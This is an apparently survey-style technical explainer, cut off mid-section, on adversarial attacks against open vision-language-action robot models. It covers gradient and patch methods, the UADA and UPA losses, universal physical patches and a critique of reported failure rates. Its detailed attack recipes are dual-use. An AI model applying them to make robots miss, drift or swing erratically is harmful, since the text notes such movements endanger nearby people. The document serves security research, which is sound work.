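# Gradient-based attacks on the actions of open vision-language-action models

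## How an open vision-language-action model turns pixels and words into movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs movements for a robot. Engineers build most VLAs by taking a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, and training it further on recordings of robot arms doing chores. Several developers publish the weights of their VLAs, the billions of numbers that determine what the network computes, so anyone can run the model or adapt it to a new robot. Anyone with the weights can also calculate how a small change to the picture would change the movement. Researchers have used that calculation to build images and instructions that make a robot miss its object, go for the wrong one or stop.

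Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, tried this on a physical arm. They computed a small colourful patch against OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and placed the patch in view of the fixed webcam that supplied pictures of a UR10e, an industrial robot arm. Over 100 trials of grasping, placing and manipulating objects, the attack worked more than 43% of the time, and the arm made erratic movements that they consider dangerous to people nearby. In simulation, the same method made every attempt fail. They describe the 43% as an attack success rate in their results but as a rise in the task failure rate in their introduction. If it includes trials that the arm would have failed anyway, the patch's own effect is smaller.

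OpenVLA was released in June 2024. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) describes it as the first fully open-source VLA of its size, and according to *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), many later models took it as their starting point. By late 2026, robot builders have newer open weights. Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots* describes π0.5, which Physical Intelligence released in 2025, as widely used. Xiaomi open-sourced Xiaomi-Robotics-1 in August 2026, according to IT之家's *小米具身基座模型 Xiaomi-Robotics-1 正式开源* (2026). In November, Runway released a 27-billion-parameter model that predicts video and actions together. Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) claims that the model scored higher than every open VLA on the RoboLab-120 benchmark, with 46.2% success by Runway's own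 comparison.

Much of the attack research still concerns OpenVLA, so many of the reported numbers are for a 2024 design. Newer models still have some things in common with it. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) lists the vision-language models that recent VLAs are built on, and the list is short: a few versions of Qwen, PaliGemma, Prismatic, SmolVLM and some others, mostly with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The part a VLA inherits from such a model is called its backbone, and it consists of the vision encoder, the language model and a layer connecting them called the projector.

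### One control step in OpenVLA

At each step, OpenVLA takes the instruction and one colour image of 224 by 224 pixels from a camera that views the arm from outside. It uses no earlier images, as *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) notes, and no readings from the arm's joints. For a given instruction, the movement therefore depends only on the current image, and the model has no other sensor data to check a tampered image against.

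The network cuts the picture into a grid of 256 squares, each 14 pixels wide, and passes them through two vision encoders. DINOv2 supplies low-level spatial detail, while SigLIP supplies higher-level meaning, closer to what the object is. OpenVLA joins the two results for each square into one long vector, and the projector, a small two-layer network, converts that vector into the format the language model uses for words. *OpenVLA* (2024), the paper that introduced the model, reports that its developers retrained both encoders along with everything else because frozen encoders did worse, with 46.7% success against 80.0% for retrained ones in early trials on real robot tasks. OpenVLA's encoders therefore differ from the publicly available DINOv2 and SigLIP, so an attacker who has only those originals has an approximation of the encoders OpenVLA uses.

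The language model, Llama 2, processes the 256 image vectors and the words of the instruction as one sequence. It then generates seven tokens, much as it would generate the next seven pieces of a text. Three stand for the change in the gripper's position along the x, y and z axes, three for the change in its rotation, and one for opening or closing it. Each of these seven dimensions is a degree of freedom (DoF). Llama generates the tokens one at a time and adds each one to the input for the next, so a wrong x movement can make the later tokens wrong too.

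OpenVLA represents robot movements as tokens so that a language model can output them. For each DoF, it takes the range of movements in the training data from the 1st to the 99th percentile, which excludes outliers, and divides it into 256 equal bins. Each bin needs its own token, but Llama's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, reserves only 100 spare slots. OpenVLA therefore overwrites the 256 least-used tokens in the vocabulary, and an output token that stands for a bin is called an action token. The model is then trained like any language model. At each position it gives every token a score, and the training loss, cross-entropy, is low when the correct action token has a high probability.

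A lookup turns the seven tokens back into seven numbers, the arm's controller carries out the movement, and the camera takes the next picture. OpenVLA runs about six of these steps per second on a single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card.

An attack that shifts an action token into the neighbouring bin barely changes the robot's movement, because the bins are narrow. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) gives the range of each DoF as −1 to +1 after normalisation, so one bin is 2/256, or about 0.0078, wide. Wang and colleagues put it at about 0.007. If the sideways movement per step runs from 2 centimetres left to 2 centimetres right, one bin is roughly 0.16 millimetres. Such a small shift still counts as a misclassification, as it would in image classification. Cross-entropy does not take the distance between bins into account. If the correct token has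 lost its probability, the loss is the same whether that probability went to the next bin or to the far end of the range.

### Other action heads

A VLA's action head turns the backbone's output into movement commands, and tokens with a lookup table are only one design for it. OpenVLA-OFT, which Kim and colleagues built on the same base model, replaces the output layer with a small network that predicts the movement values directly, a method called regression. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of π0.5, uses flow matching. Its action head starts from random numbers and shifts them in ten small steps along a learned velocity field until they form a movement.

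OpenVLA-OFT and π0 both predict several future movements at once, called an action chunk. The chunk is 8 movements long in the simulated experiments of Kim and colleagues and 50 in π0. In those experiments, the arm carried out all eight movements before the model processed another picture. One altered picture therefore affects eight movements, whereas the original OpenVLA would have processed a new picture for each movement. However, the newer models usually receive more inputs. π0 takes two or three camera images and the arm's joint angles, and the strongest version of OpenVLA-OFT adds a wrist camera and the state of the arm, so an attacker who alters one view leaves the other inputs unchanged.

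### From public weights to a gradient on the pixels

Training a network means asking, for each weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would reduce the loss. The list of answers is the gradient with respect to the weights, and software computes it by working backwards through the network with the chain rule. An attacker uses the same software and swaps what is fixed and what varies. The weights $\theta$ stay as they are, and the gradient runs with respect to the picture $x$:

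$$g = \nabla_x \, \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x, \ell),\, a^{\star}\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the instruction, $f_\theta(x,\ell)$ the model's scores for the action tokens, $a^{\star}$ the attacker's target action, and $\mathcal{L}$ a loss that falls as the output gets closer to $a^{\star}$. The gradient calculation runs backward from the scores through Llama's layers, the projector and the two encoders to the pixels. In OpenVLA, picking the highest-scoring token and looking up its bin has no useful gradient, so attackers work with the scores from just before that step. To get the scores for all seven tokens in a single pass, they also supply the earlier tokens themselves instead of waiting for the model to generate them, which is called teacher forcing.

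The gradient with respect to the image has one number for each pixel and colour channel, 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 in total, and computing it takes one forward and one backward pass. Without the weights, an attacker could try to estimate these numbers by changing each pixel value slightly and watching the robot's output. At six queries a second, that would take about seven hours for one image, and most of the changes wouldn't affect the output because they are too small to move a token into another bin.

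The large number of pixels also explains why changes too small to notice can add up. A small perturbation $\delta$ changes the loss by about $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$. If no pixel value may move by more than $\epsilon$, this sum is largest when every value moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its gradient. The sum is then $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$, which has 150,528 tiny terms, all with the same sign.

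That estimate holds only close to the starting picture, because the gradient changes as the picture does. Projected gradient descent, the standard method, therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, write the update for a VLA in its usual form:

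$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \Pi_{\Delta}\Big[\delta^{(k)} - \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L}(\delta^{(k)})\big)\Big]$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient, so every pixel moves by the same step size $\eta$ however small its gradient. The projection $\Pi_\Delta$ then brings the result back into $\Delta$, the set of perturbations that the attacker allows. For a limit of 4/255 on pixel values between 0 and 1, the projection cuts any larger change back to 4/255. With a minus sign, the update steers the output towards the attacker's chosen action, which makes the attack targeted. In an untargeted attack, the attacker puts the correct action in the loss and uses a plus sign, which drives the output away from that action. Researchers have used the same method against image classifiers for years, and VLA attacks differ from one another mostly in the loss.

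### What the attacker can change, and with how much access

A bounded perturbation changes each pixel by at most a small amount $\epsilon$. A person comparing the two images would see little or no difference, but the attacker needs access to the digital image between the camera and the model. In *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) consider such access unrealistic for a robot in the physical world, where an adversary may be unable to modify pixels.

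An adversarial patch is the more practical choice. It changes a small region completely and leaves the rest of the picture alone, which in symbols is

$$x' = (1 - M)\odot x + M \odot \delta$$

with a mask $M$ that equals 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ for multiplication pixel by pixel. There is no limit on how far the pixels inside the patch may move, only on the area. Wang and colleagues tried patches that covered 3% to 10% of the picture. At 5% that is a square about 50 pixels wide. The attacker can print such a patch and leave it on the table, and since nobody can reprint it between frames, one pattern has to work for the whole task. Ye and colleagues hold their bounded perturbations to the same standard, with a single one for all frames and all repetitions of a task.

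The remaining input is the instruction. An attacker can't change a word slightly, as they can change a pixel by 4/255, because the next token in the vocabulary is a different word. The gradient is defined only for the vectors that represent the tokens inside the network, so they can use it to guess which replacements are promising but then have to test them.

How much of this an attacker can do depends on access. An open model gives everyone white-box access, meaning access to all its weights and gradients. Xu and colleagues point out that the attacks of Wang and colleagues need this because their gradients run through the language model as well as the encoder. The attack by Xu and colleagues needs access only to the encoders, which is a form of grey-box access. It also takes less memory and time. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports that attacking ordinary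 vision-language models through the vision encoder alone used much less of both than attacking through the whole network, and remained effective.

In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a white-box attacker on a VLA computes cross-entropy on the scores of the action tokens, while a black-box attacker receives only the movement command and can only measure its squared distance from the command he wants. An attacker may lack white-box access to a robot even if its model is based on published weights, because a company may have fine-tuned the public model on private data. The attacker can then compute gradients for the public model, which is closely related to the one on the robot but not identical.

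### Why a rollout is harder to predict than a picture

Unlike a classifier, which gives one answer for one picture, a robot gets a new picture after every movement, and the movement partly determines what that picture shows. A rollout is one full attempt at a task, from the first picture to success or time-out. The effect of an attack on a rollout cannot be inferred from its effect on single frames.

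Attackers usually compute a perturbation on recorded frames. Once it works, the arm leaves the recorded path, and the perturbation is then applied to images it was not optimised for. Ye and colleagues show this in one scene, where three perturbations computed on recorded frames matched the attacker's chosen actions on those frames more closely than their own perturbation did. In the rollout, however, those three led the arm further from the intended path and failed, while theirs succeeded. One scene is little evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that an attack can have a low error on recorded frames and still fail.

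The feedback mostly helps an attacker who only wants the task to fail. Small errors accumulate, and the arm drifts into positions that the training demonstrations did not cover. VLAs do sometimes recover, though, and OpenVLA's developers saw it correct an insecure grasp. An attacker who wants the robot to carry out a different task is worse off, because the arm must get through every critical stage. As Ye and colleagues observe, a more accurate placing movement is no use if the gripper never picked the object up.

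### LIBERO and the failure rate

Most of the attack experiments take place in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles household objects. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, designed it to study how robots learn one task after another. VLA researchers borrowed its tasks and mostly ignore that purpose. The four suites in common use have ten tasks each, and every task comes with 50 demonstrations by a human operator:

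- In Spatial, the arm always has to put a bowl on a plate, but the scene contains two identical bowls and only the location tells them apart.
- Object asks the arm to pick up and place a different object in each task.
- Goal keeps the objects and the layout fixed and varies what the arm should do with them.
- Long consists of tasks with many steps, in varied scenes.

The simulator checks success automatically, using conditions such as "the bowl is on the plate". Following *OpenVLA*, researchers usually run each task 50 times, which gives 500 rollouts per suite. OpenVLA's developers fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each suite, so computing an attack on the Long copy and trying it on the Spatial copy tests transfer between two versions of the same model, not transfer to an unrelated model.

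The failure rate is the share of rollouts that do not finish the task, including those that would fail without an attack. Many OpenVLA rollouts fail without one. The table gives each unattacked model's failure rate, computed as 100 minus the success rate that Kim and colleagues list.

| Model, no attack | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 15.3% | 11.6% | 20.8% | 46.3% | 23.5% |
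| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.4% | 1.6% | 2.1% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| π0 | 3.2% | 1.2% | 4.2% | 14.8% | 5.8% |

The rows don't compare the models on equal terms, because OpenVLA has only the outside camera, while the other two also get a wrist camera and can use the state of the arm. They do show why a failure rate under attack should be compared with the same model's failure rate without one. A failure rate of 60% on Long would be a modest effect against OpenVLA and a drastic one against OpenVLA-OFT. A second baseline is useful for patches, because they cover part of the picture whatever their content. When Wang and colleagues put a patch of random noise in the scene, OpenVLA's average failure rate rose from 23.5% to 28.3%, and its failure rate on Spatial nearly doubled.

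Failure rates also vary by chance. With a failure rate near one half, the standard error is about 2 percentage points for 500 rollouts and about 7 for a single task with 50 rollouts, so a claim about one task needs a large difference to support it. The failure rate doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure either. Wang and colleagues count a rollout as failed when it exceeds the number of steps in the longest demonstration, so an arm that swings across the table, one that freezes and one that sets the bowl down just beside the plate all count the same.

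## Pushing actions as far as possible from the correct ones

An attacker who only needs the robot to fail can let the optimisation find a wrong movement, but must still choose a loss that defines "wrong". Xu and colleagues credit Wang and colleagues with the first systematic study of adversarial patches against VLAs, and most of that study concerns this choice. Besides a targeted attack, Wang and colleagues compared three untargeted losses on OpenVLA. One comes from attacks on image classifiers and only lowers the probability of the correct token. They designed the other two, the untargeted action discrepancy attack (UADA) and the untargeted position-aware attack (UPA), for robot movements.

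### Why a wrong token can be harmless

The classifier attack minimises the negative cross-entropy of the correct action token, which is the same as minimising the logarithm of its probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{plain}} = \log p_{gt}$$

Lowering this loss reduces the correct bin's score and raises the other bins' scores in proportion to their current probabilities. If the model splits most of its probability between the correct bin and a neighbouring one, most of the increase goes to that neighbour.

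Suppose the correct sideways movement is +0.30 on OpenVLA's scale from −1 to +1. The model gives the bin for that value a probability of 90% and the next bin up 8%. A patch that swaps the two probabilities raises the cross-entropy of the correct bin from 0.11 to 2.5, but the arm moves +0.308 instead of +0.30, and the gripper will most likely still close on the object.

### The action-discrepancy loss

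UADA aims for the movement farthest from the correct one instead of accepting any other bin. For each attacked degree of freedom $i$, Wang and colleagues compare the correct value $y^i_{gt}$ with both ends of the range, −1 and 1, and set the goal $y^i_{far}$ to the end farther away. For a correct movement of +0.30, the upper end is 0.70 away and the lower end is 1.30 away, so the goal is −1.

Since picking the most probable bin has no useful gradient, the loss uses a "soft" action, the average of all 256 bin values $v_b$ weighted by the probability $p^i_b$ that the model gives each bin when the patch is in view:

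$$y^i_{soft} = \sum_{b=1}^{256} p^i_b\, v_b \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{UADA}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i}\big(y^i_{soft} - y^i_{far}\big)^2\Big]$$

The expectation is over recorded frames, and the sum is over the attacked degrees of freedom, either the x position alone or all three position axes. Wang and colleagues give the bins values from 1/256 to 1. The examples here keep the scale from −1 to +1, which makes the squared distances about four times as large and changes nothing else.

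The derivative of this loss with respect to a bin's score $s_b$ shows how it differs from plain misclassification:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_b} = 2\,(y_{soft} - y_{far})\; p_b\,(v_b - y_{soft})$$

With the goal at −1, the first factor is positive, so gradient descent raises the score of every bin below the current average and lowers the score of every bin above it. The push grows with the distance from the average, and a neighbouring bin gets almost none. Because the push is also proportional to $p_b$, a far bin that starts with almost no probability moves slowly at first, which is a drawback for the attacker.

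The soft action is only a proxy for the arm's actual movement, and the two can differ. The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration, and the correct movement is +0.30 throughout.

| Probabilities with the patch in view | Soft action | UADA loss | Movement the arm makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the correct bin | +0.30 | 1.69 | +0.30 |
| All on the next bin up | +0.308 | 1.71 | +0.308 |
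| All on the bin at −0.80 | −0.80 | 0.04 | −0.80 |
| 40% on the correct bin, 60% spread evenly over twelve bins around −0.90 | −0.42 | 0.34 | +0.30 |
| 35% on the bin at −0.90, 65% spread evenly over thirteen bins around +0.30 | −0.12 | 0.77 | −0.90 |

In the fourth row the loss has fallen by 80%, but the arm still makes exactly the correct movement because no single bin near −0.90 has more than 5% of the probability. In the last row the loss is more than twice as high as in the fourth, yet the arm moves almost as far in the wrong direction as it can. This mismatch between loss and movement error disappears at zero loss, when all the probability is at the end of the range. A patch has to work on many frames at once and will rarely reach zero loss, so a lower average loss doesn't guarantee a larger movement error.

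The goal also causes problems when the correct movement is small. If the correct value is +0.02, the farthest end is −1, and if it is −0.02, the farthest end is +1. The same patch may therefore have to cause opposite errors on two nearly identical frames. A patch that always pushes left does well on one frame and badly on the other.

### The position-aware loss

UPA treats the three position values as a single arrow in space. Let $y^p$ be the correct arrow and $\hat{y}^p$ the arrow the model produces with the patch in view. Wang and colleagues minimise

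$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UPA}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\alpha\,\frac{\hat{y}^p \cdot y^p}{\|\hat{y}^p\|\,\|y^p\|} + \frac{\beta}{\|\hat{y}^p - y^p\|_2}\right]$$

The first term is the cosine of the angle between the arrows: +1 if they point the same way, 0 at a right angle and −1 if they are opposite. The second term is large when the arrows nearly coincide and shrinks as they move apart. With the published weights, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, and a correct movement of (0.3, 0, 0.4), some possible outputs score as follows:

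| Output with the patch in view | Cosine | Distance | UPA loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bin off along x | about 1 | 0.008 | about 26 |
| Same direction, twice as far | 1 | 0.50 | 1.20 |
| At a right angle, same length: (0.4, 0, −0.3) | 0 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Exactly reversed: (−0.3, 0, −0.4) | −1 | 1.00 | −0.60 |
| Farthest corner of the range: (−1, 1, −1) | −0.81 | 2.16 | −0.55 |

The near miss has the highest loss by a wide margin, so this loss also avoids the neighbouring-bin problem. Among large errors, the loss depends almost entirely on direction. A modest movement straight backwards gets a lower loss than a movement to the farthest corner, where UADA would send the arm.

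There is little evidence for the choice of weights. In their supplement, Wang and colleagues tried four combinations and got average failure rates of 86.5%, 90.5%, 89.4% and 93.4%, the last with α = 0.8. Their main results give 89.7% for what should be the same setting. That 3.7-point difference is about as large as most of the differences between combinations, so at most the lowest weight on direction looks clearly worse.

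### Computing one patch for many frames

Wang and colleagues optimised the patch the same way for every loss. They pasted it into recorded frames, tilted and rotated it at random so that it would still work from other viewpoints, and updated its pixels with the gradient of the loss. Making several updates on each batch of frames increased the movement error, though beyond a certain number, further updates added little.

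They made one set of patches using the copy of OpenVLA fine-tuned for LIBERO's Long suite and frames from that suite. They made the other using the original OpenVLA and frames from BridgeData V2, a collection of 60,096 trajectories from real robots. They call the second set "physical", but they tested both sets in simulated LIBERO rollouts against all four fine-tuned copies of the model. They kept each patch at a fixed spot, chosen for each suite so that it didn't cover the objects or the robot.

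### Normalised action discrepancy

The failure rate says nothing about how far the arm strayed. Wang and colleagues therefore added a measure called normalised action discrepancy (NAD). For each attacked degree of freedom, they divide the error by the largest error that was possible in that frame, and then average over the attacked degrees of freedom $I$:

$$\text{NAD} = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I} \frac{|a^i - a^i_{gt}|}{d^i_{max}}$$

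Here $a^i$ is the model's movement, $a^i_{gt}$ the correct one, and $d^i_{max}$ the distance from the correct movement to the farther end of the range. NAD is 0% for a perfect output and 100% for the farthest possible one. In the one-axis example, where the largest possible error is 1.30, the neighbouring bin gives 0.6% and a movement of −0.80 gives 85%. The two rows where the soft action and the arm disagree give 0% and 92%, the reverse of what you would expect from their losses.

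The same error can give different NAD values. An error of 0.5 counts as 50% if the correct movement was 0 and as 25% if it was at one end of the range. NAD also covers only single recorded frames, not rollouts, so it doesn't measure what happens after the arm leaves the recorded path.

### Results in simulation

The failure rates below are averages over the four LIBERO suites, each with 500 rollouts.

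| Condition | Attacked axes | NAD, patch from LIBERO Long | Failure rate | NAD, patch from BridgeData | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | | | 23.5% | | 23.5% |
| Random noise patch | | | 28.3% | | 28.3% |
| Plain misclassification | x | 14.1% | 99.8% | 26.7% | 73.8% |
| Plain misclassification | x, y, z | 11.4% | 99.5% | 23.8% | 78.8% |
| UADA | x | 21.0% | 99.8% | 32.6% | 96.8% |
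| UADA | x, y, z | 17.9% | 100% | 27.7% | 100% |
| UPA | x, y, z | 14.5% | 89.7% | 26.9% | 70.7% |

With the patches from LIBERO Long, failure rates can't show whether UADA is stronger than plain misclassification, because plain misclassification already makes almost every rollout fail. On the x axis, the robot finished 5 of 2,000 rollouts under plain misclassification and 4 under UADA. Measured by NAD, UADA's error is about one and a half times as large on the x axis (21.0% against 14.1%), and the ratio is similar on three axes. Wang and colleagues care about the size of the error because larger movements tend to be more dangerous to people and surroundings. Plots of the arm's path also show small deviations under plain misclassification and large ones under UADA.

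NAD measures the size of the error, though, and a larger error doesn't always do more harm to the task. On the same three axes, UPA has a higher NAD than plain misclassification but a lower failure rate, with both sets of patches. This may be because NAD doesn't account for the error's direction over time. An error that alternates between left and right can have the same NAD as one that always goes left, but only the second carries the arm away from the object.

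The measurements also weaken the argument against plain misclassification. If that attack mostly pushed tokens into the neighbouring bin, its NAD would be below 1%. A NAD of 14.1% corresponds to an average error of roughly 18 to 36 bins, depending on where the correct movement lies. Some of that error may be OpenVLA's own, because Wang and colleagues give no NAD for the model without a patch or with a random one. Even so, although the attack's goal allows a shift of only one bin, the attack does not seem to have usually produced one.

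With the BridgeData patches, failure rates are below the ceiling and UADA is clearly ahead, at 96.8% against 73.8% on the x axis. The two NAD columns are not comparable with each other because Wang and colleagues computed them on different recordings. BridgeData has more varied scenes and movements, which they think leaves more room for large errors.

Another way to avoid the ceiling effect is to test the patches on a more resistant model. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, computed patches on OpenVLA with the losses of Wang and colleagues and tested them on OpenVLA-OFT, with 100 rollouts per suite. Without a patch, a version fine-tuned on all four suites succeeded in 98.25% of rollouts. With patches from LIBERO and all three position axes under attack, it succeeded in 52.75% under plain misclassification and 41.25% under UADA. With BridgeData patches, the success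 rates were 85.25% and 65.0%. On versions fine-tuned for one suite each, however, the two losses were within about 3 points of each other in every comparison, so any advantage of UADA there was too small to detect.

The patches are much less effective on a model with a different design. Wang and colleagues tested theirs on LLaRA, another open model, in a simulator called VIMA. LLaRA's failure rate rose from 10.0% to at most 16.3% at the easiest of four difficulty levels and from 66.2% to at most 76.4% at the hardest. They didn't test a random patch for comparison, so it isn't clear how much of the rise comes from the pattern. In the trials on the real UR10e arm, 43% of attempts failed with the patch in view. They counted only tasks that OpenVLA completed without the patch, so ordinary failures should account for little of that number.

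### How much damage does a random patch do?

Wang and colleagues found that a patch of random noise lowered OpenVLA's performance by only about 5 points. Xu and colleagues found a far larger effect with the same type of noise and a patch of about the same size, 50 by 50 pixels. The averages here come from their figures for the four suites.

| Model | Measured by | Failure rate, no patch | Failure rate, random patch |
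|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Wang and colleagues | 23.5% | 28.3% |
| OpenVLA | Xu and colleagues | 25.3% | 46.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Xu and colleagues | 2.8% | 14.3% |
| π0 | Xu and colleagues | 14.7% | 19.4% |

On the Long suite, Xu and colleagues found that OpenVLA failed 74.9% of the time with a random patch in view and 48.1% of the time without one. The most likely reason for the disagreement is where the patches were placed. Wang and colleagues put theirs where they hid nothing important, whereas Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a patch pasted into recorded images may sometimes cover an important object.

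How many failures the optimised pattern adds depends on the baseline. If a random patch produces 28.3% failures, a patch that produces 100% adds about 72 points. With the baseline of Xu and colleagues, it adds about 53 points, and only 25 on Long. With either baseline, the optimised patches still cause far more failures than noise.

Xu and colleagues also reran both attacks on OpenVLA and got an average failure rate of 97.4% for each. They did not find the 10-point deficit that Wang and colleagues measured for UPA in simulation, which is another reason not to rank attacks by small differences when failure rates are near 100%.

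### Patches from the first frames of a rollout

*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who has seen only the beginning of a rollout. The attacker builds a patch from the first 10 to 40 frames and the arm's movements and positions in those frames, then keeps it fixed for the rest of the task. The paper describes earlier attacks as needing the entire rollout, which is only loosely accurate, since the patches of Wang and colleagues (2024), a different team, were made from recordings of other tasks and still worked on new ones.

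Xiaofei Wang and colleagues first choose where to put the patch. When the language model processes a word of the instruction, it gives some squares of the image more weight than others, and these weights are called attention. The researchers take the weights from the last frame they have seen and place the patch over the three-by-three block of squares, 42 pixels wide, with the most attention.

The loss has two parts. For each noun in the instruction, such as "bowl", they compute the centre of the attention with and without the patch, and one part of the loss falls as the two centres move apart. The other part concerns the path of the gripper. They take its positions so far, extend the path in 100 random directions and fit a smooth curve $\mathbf{r}(t)$ through each version. Then they compute how sharply it bends:

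$$\kappa(t) = \frac{\|\mathbf{r}'(t) \times \mathbf{r}''(t)\|}{\|\mathbf{r}'(t)\|^3}$$

They train the patch to turn the model's predicted movements in the direction that adds the sharpest bend. Robot motion normally avoids sharp bends and jerks, so they use added curvature as a proxy for irregular motion, not as a direct measure of task failure. They call their access grey-box, but the attacker needs the model's attention weights and gradients from its predicted movements, which is much more than access to the vision encoder alone.

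Their attack success rate is simply the share of rollouts that fail. The averages over the four suites for OpenVLA are:

| Frames seen | UADA | UPA | Their attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23.6% | 34.1% | 58.7% |
| 30 | 58.9% | 55.9% | 81.0% |

UADA and UPA fall far short of the ceiling here, partly because they get so few frames and much less optimisation. Xiaofei Wang and colleagues gave every method 50 iterations, while the 2024 team ran 2,000 iterations with 50 updates in each. The comparison therefore shows which loss works best on a tight budget, but gives little evidence of how UADA performs with a full one.

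Both parts of the new loss contribute. With 30 frames, the failure rate drops from 81.0% to 64.2% without the attention part and to 67.0% without the bending part. Placement also matters, since on the Goal suite a patch at the attention peak did better than one at a random spot. However, a patch over the most important squares may hide the object the robot needs, and Xiaofei Wang and colleagues give no simulated result for a random patch in the same place and no failure rate without a patch. They report 12.0% failures on Long for UADA with 10 frames, but the other teams measured 46% to 48% for the same model there with no attack. Wang and colleagues may have kept only rollouts that the model completes unattacked, but their definition of the measure doesn't mention this, so their figures are safest to compare with one another.

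They also report a second measure that includes delay. A failed rollout counts as 1, and a completed one counts as the share of the spare time before the timeout that the attack used. If a task normally takes 100 steps, takes 160 under attack and times out at 220, the score is 60/121, or about 0.5. UADA's 12.0% failure rate on Long becomes 73.3% on this measure, so the attack used about 70% of the spare time in completed rollouts on average. Like NAD, this measure reflects damage that the failure rate doesn't include.

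On a real arm, OpenVLA put a bottle into a pot in 72% of 50 attempts without a patch and in 12% with one. Its success at moving a toy tiger between two bowls fell from 58% to 8%. The printed patch was 18 centimetres square and stood upright on a support facing the camera. The drops are too large to be chance, but there was no control with a blank or random board of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the pattern.

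### One pattern for many tasks

In a universal attack, the attacker computes one pattern and uses it on many images, tasks or even models. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, made such a pattern for the surface of a ball with a radius of 3 centimetres. They write that research on attacks against VLAs is "virtually non-existent" and claim that theirs is the first universal physical attack on these models.

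The literature doesn't support either claim. Yang and colleagues themselves call the 2024 study by Wang and colleagues pioneering, and a patch from that study, computed on the Long suite, already worked on the tasks of the other three suites. In 2025, Xu and colleagues described their patch as universal and tested their attack on π0, one of the two models that Yang and colleagues attack. Lu and colleagues also claimed the first universal and transferable patch for VLAs that year, and presented it at CVPR in 2026. Their patch cut the success rate of the OpenVLA-OFT version fine-tuned on all suites to 5.75% in simulation, without access to that model.

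More followed in 2026. *VLA-Hijack* (2026) describes a single patch that makes VLAs fail across tasks, and *Hidden in Plain Sight* optimises one patch over many scenes. *UniTexture* (2026) covers an object with one texture for several tasks, and it cites earlier work that put adversarial textures on three-dimensional objects but needed a separate one for each task. The reference list of Yang and colleagues stops in 2025, so they may have written the claim well before the paper appeared, but it would have been an exaggeration then too.

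Their experiment does add an object that works on two models with continuous action heads and two robot arms, and needs no gradients. They attacked π0 and RDT, a model with 1.2 billion parameters that generates movements by gradually removing noise. They justify the gradient-free method by saying that these models' internals are inaccessible, but π0's are accessible, since Xu and colleagues computed patches from its vision encoder.

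Their method, simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, estimates a gradient by trial. It shifts every pixel of the pattern $P$ up or down at random by a small amount $c$, runs the robot with the shifted pattern, then runs it again with all the shifts reversed:

$$\nabla_P \mathcal{L} \approx \frac{\mathcal{L}(P + c\Delta) - \mathcal{L}(P - c\Delta)}{2c}\,\Delta^{-1}$$

The entries of $\Delta$ are +1 or −1. Two evaluations give a noisy estimate of the gradient for all 49,152 values of the pattern at once, whereas changing one value at a time would take tens of thousands of evaluations. The optimisation took about a week on one A100 GPU. The loss combines the distance from the normal path, task failure, abrupt changes of direction, and a penalty that keeps the pattern smooth. As printed, the terms for path distance and task failure grow when the attack succeeds, although the algorithm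 minimises the loss. Presumably two minus signs are missing.

Yang and colleagues tested the ball on 13 tasks in RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots, and placed it at random for each trial. In simple scenes, the success rate fell by an average of 39.9 points for π0 and 32.3 for RDT. The drops were no larger in scenes with clutter and changing light, at 33.8 points for π0 and 31.2 for RDT. Both models ended up near 2% in these scenes, which the team reads as a sign that complex scenes make VLAs much more vulnerable. But the models succeeded in only about a third of those trials without the ball, so the drop was limited by the floor of 0%, just as the rise in OpenVLA's failure rate was limited by the ceiling of 100%.

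The paper reports no trial with a plain ball, which might also distract a robot, but its comparison of losses gives a rough idea of that effect. A ball with a texture optimised only for abrupt changes of direction, which would be just as much in the way, lowered success by 7.7 to 11.6 points. Unless that texture helped the robot, the presence of a ball explains at most about that much of the drop, and the pattern explains the rest. On a real two-armed robot and five tasks, the printed ball cut the average success rate from 60.2% to 28.4% for π0 and from 43.2% to 17.6% for RDT.

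## Making the robot carry out an action the attacker chose

Researchers call an attack targeted when the attacker picks the result, but they use the word for three different kinds of result. Suppose a user asks for a carrot and the attacker wants the robot to pick up the knife lying next to it. The attack could achieve any of these:

- A chosen action: on one camera frame, the model outputs the value the attacker picked, such as a movement of −0.5 along the x axis.
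- A chosen path: over many steps, the arm follows a route the attacker laid down.
- A chosen task: the rollout ends with the knife in the gripper.

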